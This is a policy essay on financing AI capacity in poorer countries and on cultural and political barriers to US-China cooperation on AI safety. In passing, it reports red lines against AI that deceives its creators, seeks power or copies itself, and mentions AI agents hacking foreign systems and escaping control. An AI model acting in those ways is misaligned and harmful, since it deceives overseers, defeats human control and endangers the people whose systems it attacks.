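About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Almost a third of the region's rural schools lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack secure internet access. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* therefore recommends "small AI", cheap tools that people can use through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

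Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with specialized AI data centres in 2025. Other countries can rent chips abroad, but this requires foreign currency and a good connection, and it sends their data out of the country. They do not need enough compute to train a frontier model. In a November 2026 brief, the UN scientific panel said countries could adapt open models at modest cost with rented compute and local data (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)).

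**Data in local languages.** The UN's AI panel finds that investment is scarcest in data, although data are the easiest part of AI to reuse. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) notes that people speak over 7,000 languages, but developers train their models on only a fraction of them. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites Gates Foundation figures showing that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. A telephone advice service for farmers would be useless at that error rate. But the panel says over 1,000 languages already have the foundations for better models.

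High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team to respond if an AI agent breaks into a hospital.

In 2024, 84% of the least-developed countries had no national AI strategy. Even in countries that have one, officials may not be able to check a supplier's claims about a model. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* recommends working with native speakers to write the questions used to test AI models.

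### The UN's proposed fund

In July 2025 Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report that governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 ("AI nascent") to 4 ("AI developers"). Tier 0 countries have few experts, little usable data and unreliable power. In tier 1 countries, universities or government institutions have basic compute and run trials in fields such as health and farming.

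The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It would pay for a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, and help each country write a strategy and work with others.

Guterres expects most recipients to be among the 92 least-developed, landlocked and small island countries. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost roughly $500,000, so each country could buy just over 1,000 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Countries would get much more from spending the money on training, data and rented compute.

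A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. It could also pay in stages as countries reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. Guterres also suggests other sources:

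- Technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions.
- Donors could make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the fund could sell bonds against those pledges to get the money early.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.
- Development banks could lend alongside the fund.

The bonds have the best precedent, because similar ones nearly doubled the money available to the vaccine alliance Gavi in its first five years. But they only bring forward money that donors have already promised. The platform donations look less promising. Raising $3 billion in a year at the highest rate would require $6 trillion of transactions, close to all online retail sales worldwide. Guterres's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that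 pace, the AI fund would need 23 years to collect $3 billion. In France, the airline charge is also a tax that passengers have to pay, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

### Pledged and paid by December 2026

According to UN News, Guterres told the India summit in February 2026 that the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

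On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The hosts' closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, but it contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors for the fund, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. No pledge had become public by early December, and the fund does not exist yet. The UN's online tracker, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless marks the financing milestone as completed, because the task was to submit a report.

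Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to raise the money at a bad time. Donors have pledged an initial $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility, one of the main environmental funds, for the four years to June 2030 (GreenTech Lead's *Global Environment Facility secures $3.9 billion pledge*), compared with $5.3 billion for the previous four years. An AI fund of $3 billion would need about three quarters as much as this established fund has just raised.

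Governments have been readier to offer expertise than money. A UN-supported network for AI training and cooperation grew from just over 20 centres in July to 27 across five regions by November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A government can nominate a centre it already pays for, which is much cheaper than contributing to a fund.

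### Other offers

The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later, it was using just over 10% of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The country's export finance office runs the scheme and can lend to African governments that buy from Emirati companies. The OECD has estimated that tying aid to the donor's own suppliers raises costs by 15 to 30%. But exporters have a commercial reason to find projects quickly, which may be why this money is already in use and the UN's is not.

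The United States also promotes its own suppliers. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, including chips, models, security and applications. Federal agencies may support the sales with loans and guarantees. The order is meant to spread American technology and standards and reduce dependence on AI from rival countries. Buyers get a working system sooner than they could build one, but they remain subject to American export controls, which the US government has already used to cut off foreign users of a model.

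Foundations attach fewer commercial conditions. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, about $400 million each for education and health and $100 million each for farming and language data, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*. It is also working with OpenAI on a $50 million programme for clinics in Rwanda. Current AI, a foundation backed by France, Google and others, started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for AI that serves the public, Fortune (2025) reported. Canada's development research agency and its partners run a C$110 million programme (IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025)).

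Some companies have promised more than the UN is asking for. According to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*, Microsoft promised over $12 billion for data centres, connectivity and training in the Global South, and Nvidia promised $10 million a year for training. Much of Microsoft's money goes into facilities it uses to sell services, so it is also a business investment.

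| Offer | Money | Main condition | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | $1–3 billion proposed, no public pledges | Milestones, if the fund pays in stages | Mainly the recipient country |
| UAE initiative | $1 billion, just over 10% in use | Buying from Emirati companies | The buyer, which may owe a loan |
| US export programme | Loans and guarantees, no fixed total | American suppliers and export rules | The supplier usually keeps the models |
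| Gates Foundation | $1 billion over two years | The foundation chooses the projects | Depends on the project |
| Current AI | $400 million at first | Public-interest use | The public, in principle |
| Microsoft | Over $12 billion | Microsoft chooses the investments | Microsoft owns its data centres |

Development banks do the most to meet basic needs such as electricity. The World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, largely through loans, and participating governments commit to reforming their power sectors. The African Development Bank has also begun an AI programme with the UN Development Programme in five countries, according to Whitehead (2026) in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, but it still has to raise the money. African governments resolved in 2025 to create their own $60 billion AI fund. Guterres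 warned that several recent AI funding announcements left the source of the money unclear. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

The India summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely, but no common fund. India's domestic scheme for sharing compute may be a more useful model. The government rents out chips from a national pool of over 38,000 for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools for poorer countries. If ten countries pooled 100 chips each, a job that would take one country ten days on its own chips could take about a day on the pool. The countries would have to agree on where to put the chips and whose work goes first.

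### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to share AI profits directly. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Companies might agree now because such profits are unlikely and nobody knows which company would make them.

Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year and a company accepts the illustrative brackets below. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

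| Annual profit | Share of world output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $160 billion, about what the oil company Saudi Aramco earned in its record year of 2022, would owe 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million. A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion plus 20% of $1.8 trillion. That comes to about $371 billion, which is 12% of its profit and more than a hundred times the UN fund's target.

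Ordinary taxes could raise as much, but they would go to the company's home government, which would not have to share the money with other countries. The clause could reserve money for those countries, but it would be hard to enforce. A company could lower its reported profit by spending more on data centres, and one that earned 2.5% of world output might be too powerful for a court to control. Competitors that had not signed would keep all their profits. The clause would also not help a ministry that needs staff next year.

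No frontier developer has publicly adopted such a clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The non-profit can spend its money abroad but does not have to. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledge does not bind the company.

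### Whether sharing benefits buys safety

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best evidence that benefits can draw countries into common rules. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay the extra costs of replacing the harmful chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided over $4 billion, and countries have phased out almost all of these chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join.

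China and India could give up the chemicals their factories made or used. Countries without an AI industry have no frontier models to restrict, but they could still promise to report incidents, share test results and refuse to host developers trying to escape stricter rules elsewhere. Guterres has not made such promises a condition of money from the fund. His examples of milestones for debt relief are a minimum amount of compute, a number of trained professionals and a national strategy.

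allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that in Bridgetown Guterres also called for talks on shared safety measures, testing and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that need help applying them. The fund could pay for that support, but recipients may resent conditions that others wrote. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September that developing countries must not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

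Donors also have to deliver the money they promise. In 2009, rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They didn't reach that sum until 2022, mostly through loans, and the delay strained later climate talks. An AI fund that offered money in return for safety commitments and then failed to pay could strain AI negotiations in the same way.

Some aid improves safety without changing anyone's incentives. UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, not only at the frontier. A country with an incident response team can disconnect a faulty system sooner, whether or not it has promised anything in return for the aid. This safety benefit is a stronger argument for funding the poorest countries than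 the hope of buying their restraint, and it supports paying for testers and response teams before chips.

Critics worry that aid could spread dangerous capabilities, and nuclear history offers some support for this. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Researchers disagree about how typical this was. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, while Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) concluded that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to do so. Training officials or recording Yoruba speech adds little danger, particularly when anyone can already download capable models. Large groups of chips are riskier, but pooling them regionally would at least put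 them in fewer, known places.

Aid can also make countries more dependent on foreign companies. McNeil argues in Tech Policy Press that the UN has since 2019 favoured private investment and the spread of AI into new markets. This criticism fits the Emirati and American offers better than the UN fund, because they are designed to win customers. Grants for local data and open models give countries resources they can keep if a supplier withdraws.

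Buyers can set conditions too. At Bridgetown, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to shut off a foreign model in an emergency. She wanted the shut-off power to be a condition of the sale. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a fund that buys for dozens of countries might succeed. Gavi normally pays only for vaccines that the World Health Organization has assessed as safe and effective, so manufacturers must meet that standard to sell to it. An AI fund could refuse to pay for any model that had not passed independent tests in its users' languages. Gavi has this influence because it helps vaccinate about half the world's children. An AI fund with $3 billion would have much less influence, since investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in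 2025.

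## Cultural and political obstacles to cooperation

A joint test or an incident channel works only if governments believe at least some of what they tell each other. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that this trust is easier to build than it looks. The five researchers worked in Cambridge and Beijing, and two of them later led the World Internet Conference plan. The paper claims that misunderstandings account for more of the mistrust between East Asia and the West, and real disagreements for less, than people usually suppose. It also claims that countries can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

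### The case for optimism

China and the West misunderstand each other's approaches to privacy. Western writers often assume that China cares little about it, but in November 2019 the Chinese police ministry banned 100 apps for mishandling personal data. Chinese scholars tend to treat the United States as the whole West and miss how much European privacy law differs. China's "social credit" system was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and corrupt local officials, but the Western press described it as a single score for 1.4 billion people.

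These examples show that misunderstandings exist, but not how much of the mistrust comes from them. Accurate information can also reveal a real disagreement. The app bans restrained companies but barely address what the police may collect. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity. Someone who learns about both the bans and the police app understands China better but may trust its government less.

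Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that many subjects need no common rule. Countries may weigh the trade-offs of AI in health care differently, and a single standard could do harm. Agreement matters most for military AI that could escalate a conflict and for systems that one region builds and another uses.

Where countries need a common rule, they can support it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and the philosopher John Rawls called a related idea an overlapping consensus. Suppose three governments agree that AI must never launch a nuclear weapon. One believes only a human should make that decision, another wants its leader to keep control of the arsenal, and the third fears a software error. But if someone then builds an AI that only advises leaders on when to launch, the first two governments may accept it while the third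 objects, and the rule does not settle who is right.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that norms may become too thin to mean anything if different traditions justify them in very different ways. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier when several traditions each have serious reasons for it, as with human rights. The UN's record offers some support for both views. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI that China co-sponsored, and in July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building that the United States co-sponsored. In the American resolution, the Assembly asks states not to use AI systems that violate human rights law, but the resolution has no enforcement mechanism.

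Narrower agreements may be more substantive. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting critical incidents and a standard definition of them that includes stolen model weights and harmful autonomous cyberattacks. Two governments could adopt both measures without discussing ideology.

An agreement must also influence powerful states and companies. The 2020 paper cites the experts who helped shape Cold War arms control and the treaty on the ozone layer, and the more than 4,000 Google employees who protested against a Pentagon project in 2018. Google did not renew that contract, but such victories can be temporary. In February 2025, the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

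The paper ends with four recommendations, all addressed to universities and researchers:

- Set up joint research projects, for instance on which supposed differences in values are real.
- Translate the most important papers and policy documents, and publish them in several languages.
- Rotate major conferences between continents.
- Create exchange programmes for doctoral students and young researchers.

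*The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) describes a series of meetings from 2019 to 2022 that came to include speakers from Malaysia, South Africa and Brazil. The researchers concede that such steps cannot overcome political tension or inequalities of power.

### What surveys and moral dilemmas show

Any division in values between East and West should appear in opinion surveys. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and Americans separately, but did not survey China. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea.

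Later that year, the public relations firm Edelman did include China in a poll of about 5,000 people in five countries. It found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey but among the more trusting in Edelman's. The answers depend heavily on the question, since people can trust a chatbot and still fear what AI will do to their jobs.

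A larger study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Overall, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected some of it to be international.

People who want international rules may still distrust the governments that would write them. When Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

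The best-known study of moral choices across cultures is *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad and colleagues (2018). Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers varied nine features, such as the characters' number, age and social status, and measured how much each changed a character's chance of being spared. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that the researchers called Eastern, which included Japan but also Saudi Arabia.

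The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men with a university education. The test also forced them to discriminate, whereas most people chose to treat everyone equally regardless of age, sex or status when Bigman and Gray (2020) gave them that option. Some of the cultural differences may therefore come from the test's design. The dilemmas are also far removed from most questions of AI security. The relevant finding is that all the clusters preferred to save more lives, which fits the 2020 paper's suggestion that cultures will find it easier to agree on outcomes to avoid.

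### Information, interests and values

Disagreements between governments have different causes, and dialogue helps with some more than others.

| Cause | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten | Translation, shared data, direct contact |
| Interests | Poorer countries want training and compute first, while others want money and time to go to safety | Bargaining and payment |
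| Values | Whether the police may use AI to watch an entire minority | Leaving the subject out, or refusing to cooperate on it |

The dispute over American chip controls has all three causes. Governments disagree about whether the controls slow China's military (information), the controls protect an American lead (interests), and some supporters do not want to equip a state that closely monitors its citizens (values). Settling the factual question would not resolve the conflicts over interests and values. Better information helps most in cases like the assurance game, where a small correction can persuade a state to cooperate if it is already almost sure that its rival will be cautious.

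In the Fudan University journal *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), Li Yan of a Chinese state think tank similarly treats conflicting interests and cultural diversity as separate obstacles. Li suggests starting with small forms of cooperation where common ground is largest, an approach close to that of the 2020 paper.

### When translations differ

The 2020 paper's example of a harmful translation is an English version of China's 2017 AI plan. This widely used version gave the plan's goal for 2030 as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", while workshop participants translated it as "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Chinese has no articles, so the original allows either reading. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, later told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI". But the translation was not the only reason for alarm,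 because the plan also calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level.

The Chinese word *anquan* causes a more persistent problem, because it means both safety and security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the change was hard to express in Chinese. The overlap also affects tests, since a 2024 Chinese technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must cover in *anquan* tests of chatbots, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A model can do well on many of the test questions by refusing to discuss politics. Another government that accepted the result as proof of safety might still not know whether the model helps people make pathogens.

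"Controllable" has several meanings. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for "controllability" alongside safety, reliability and fairness. Western safety researchers would take this to mean that people can correct a system or switch it off. Chinese officials also use the word to mean that a technology does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the government controls what a system produces.

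Two governments could both promise "human-centred" AI and disagree completely about whether it allows facial recognition in every street. The European Union connects its AI rules with health, safety and the fundamental rights of individuals. In Chinese politics, the corresponding phrases usually refer to the people as a whole, whose interests the Communist Party says it represents. Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance"), mentions the idea together with disaster relief, poverty and fair access to education. The meanings still overlap, since Zhang also cites UNESCO's principles on human rights and dignity.

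Even when scientists write a text together, its versions in different languages can differ. In April 2026, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement in London about attacks that use AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original and the official Chinese translation, which differ in several places.

| Subject | English | Chinese (translated back) |
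|---|---|---|
| What states should promise | Prevention efforts | Joint efforts at prevention |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| "Non-state actors" | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities | Actors without government authorization |
| Laboratory accidents and deliberate biological attacks | "Biosafety" and "biosecurity" | One term, *shengwu anquan*, for both |

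The third difference could matter most, because if a treaty contained both definitions, each government could rely on the one that suited it. Suppose a private company hacks foreign hospitals under contract to a ministry. The English definition plausibly covers the company as a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese one excludes it because a government authorized the work. American prosecutors have accused a Chinese company of hacking for the state in this way. Zhang proposes that countries first agree on neutral definitions of technical terms. Software now translates long documents cheaply, which provides part of what the 2020 paper recommends, but people still have to decide whether both sides mean the same thing.

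### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The London statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a practical test of the optimistic argument. The series is Track 2 diplomacy, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) defines as informal talks between academics, former officials and others outside government. Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, an independent organization, runs the series.

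IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings. The table adds the fifth.

| Meeting | Main points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should coordinate to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: no AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyberattacks |
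| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good that needs emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine human control, so governments should require testing and set verifiable red lines |
| London, April 2026 | States face a common threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse |

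The participants have gradually moved towards threats that are easier for rivals to discuss. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the first statement said AI might pose an existential risk to humanity. The London statement focuses on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, so neither Washington nor Beijing has to admit that its own laboratories are the danger. It is also more specific, calling on governments and developers to set levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to write those levels into law.

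The signatories show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on severe risks. Zeng Yi signed the first three statements and Ó hÉigeartaigh the fourth, so both have tried the advice they gave in the 2020 paper. But people who accept an invitation to such a meeting are probably worried already, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what sceptical scientists think, and weaker still of what generals or trade ministers think.

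### Whether the statements reached policy

Senior Chinese officials met the scientists after the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, and the officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm about the statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025. IDAIS's account of its first four meetings mentions no comparable visit to senior officials in Washington.

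ITU credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations. The timing makes this plausible. The Ditchley statement appeared just before the Bletchley summit, whose declaration also warned about losing control of AI. The Beijing statement, which proposed red lines for AI, came two months before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for severe risks. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. But governments had many other advisers, and some Western companies had already published such plans. According to a civil society tracker cited by ITU, only six of the 16 companies had fully kept their promises as of February 2025.

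In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to have red lines for AI in operation by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many of them had signed the Beijing statement but expected American opposition to block concrete action. With less than a month left, no international agreement on red lines is in force.

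London's request for legal rules has had little more success. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other American companies signed a voluntary White House safety accord with no formal enforcement, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The next month about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and for a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and has described the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. The dialogues have helped create a shared vocabulary and have reached officials, but no government is known to have changed a binding rule because of them.

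### Visas and suspicion at home

Researchers must be able to meet before they can correct each other's mistakes. Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend a leading AI conference in 2018. Partly for this reason, the organizers of another large conference chose Ethiopia for 2020, but they moved it online because of the pandemic. They finally held it in Africa in 2023, in Rwanda.

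Security rules are the bigger obstacle to cooperation between China and the United States. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes support China's military. The rule may stop some spying, but a visa officer cannot easily tell a student of AI safety from one who will work on weapons, because both learn much the same techniques. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that the travellers would reveal secrets.

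People who can travel may still prefer not to. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a series of federal investigations into ties with China. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. China widened its definition of espionage in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data, so scientists there also have reason to be careful. Several participants at the 2019 workshop behind the 2020 paper knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organizers had excluded Chinese experts.

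Such fears affect whether people attend informal talks and what they say there. A Chinese scientist can safely discuss terrorists, and an American can safely discuss software flaws, but either may avoid criticizing their own government or describing unpublished work. Informal talks are therefore likely to produce more agreement on outside threats than on the two governments' conduct.

### Defining risk as a contest

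Dong Ting of Tsinghua University doubts that better understanding would end the rivalry. Experts repeatedly identify common risks and call for cooperation at conferences, and then their countries go back to competing. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that this happens because defining the risk is part of the competition. Nobody can yet prove whether unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover is the greatest danger of AI, whereas a bomb's blast can be measured. Each government and company can therefore promote the definition that favours it.

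In Dong's account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies essential partners in controlling those models. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience with data protection, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong does not dismiss the risks or the value of cooperation, and proposes that countries test different systems of rules in "competitive governance laboratories" and learn from the results.

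This theory predicts that governments will interpret new evidence to suit their interests, whereas Bengio expects the evidence to bring them together. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that an agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. Events in 2026 gave both views some support. After AI agents broke into foreign systems, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, as Bengio would expect. But they announced it under different names and have not defined what counts as an incident, which is the kind of dispute Dong describes.

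Dong's description of the United States was out of date when it appeared, since the Trump administration had stopped emphasizing existential risk months earlier. The theory can attribute this change to a change of interests, but it could explain almost any position that way. Letting countries test different rules also works best when mistakes stay local. Countries can compare rules for chatbots in schools after a few years, but they could not learn in the same way from an engineered epidemic that began in the country with the weakest rules.

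### The human-rights objection

Some people oppose cooperating with authoritarian governments even when both sides understand each other. Techniques that make a model refuse to help build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre, and systems that monitor users for misuse can also identify dissidents. Joint projects may also give a repressive state prestige, and diplomats may drop human rights from a text to keep that state in the negotiations.

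Brookings (2021) proposed building cooperation on "commonly agreed democratic principles", which would avoid much of this problem. But it acknowledged differences even within its own forum of like-minded governments, and these have since grown. According to Transformer, the Trump administration complained in its AI plan that international codes of conduct promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Limiting cooperation to democracies would also exclude China, one of the two countries with the most frontier developers.

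According to the objection, agreements with China will contain little about rights, and the London statement largely supports this. It recommends checking users' identities and monitoring them for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy", but does not mention censorship or political surveillance. An April 2026 initiative by Chinese scientific associations, reported by China Daily, calls for "common human values" and respect for different social systems. A government could cite respect for its social system to reject criticism based on common values.

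There is less evidence that the dialogues have helped anyone repress people. Their statements are public and contain recommendations, not surveillance tools. The risk depends on what the participants share. A warning that an AI agent has escaped gives a police state little new power, but software that detects forbidden requests could give it much more. The objection is therefore a strong reason to limit technical cooperation but a weak reason to refuse incident notification, because warnings also protect people living under the authoritarian government.

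### Scholars who reject the two-power frame

The 2020 paper concentrates on East Asia, Europe and North America because those regions lead the development and governance of AI. Of the 28 countries taking part in one international committee on AI standards, 22 were from these regions. The paper calls for other countries to have more influence, but its own focus also underrepresents them. The published signatory lists for the first four IDAIS meetings include nobody with an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

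Critics from the Global South think that a better understanding between Washington and Beijing could leave this inequality in place. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by the South African computer scientist Shakir Mohamed and two colleagues, compares parts of the AI industry with colonial rule. For example, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its methods for influencing voters in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in Western countries. On this view, the people who bear a technology's risks need power over its use, which an invitation to a dialogue does not give them.

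Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that widely adopted ethical frameworks fail outside the cultures that produced them. They described frameworks that clash with local ideas of harm and fairness, institutions that leave little room to adapt them, and inequalities that determine who takes part. They wanted to change how governance works, not just adjust existing frameworks. In AI Time Journal's *Why is International Cooperation vital for Artificial Intelligence?*, Malaysian security analyst Elina Noor said that Chinese competition challenges American dominance but could force other countries to choose between China and the United States.

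Chinese writers often make similar complaints about the West. Zhang, for example, calls China a technological leader within the Global South. Critics of framing AI governance around two powers would not readily accept China as their spokesman, because a Zambian ministry can depend on a Chinese supplier as much as on an American one.

These scholars predict that agreements between the two powers will neglect all other countries. The US–China incident channel supports this prediction because it doesn't require either government to warn a third country. Countries do not yet fully face the exclusive choice that Noor feared. Kenya belongs to both the Western-led testing network and the new organization in Shanghai, and many governments buy from both American and Chinese companies. Dealing with both sides gives these countries some room to bargain, but more easily over prices and training than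 over safety.
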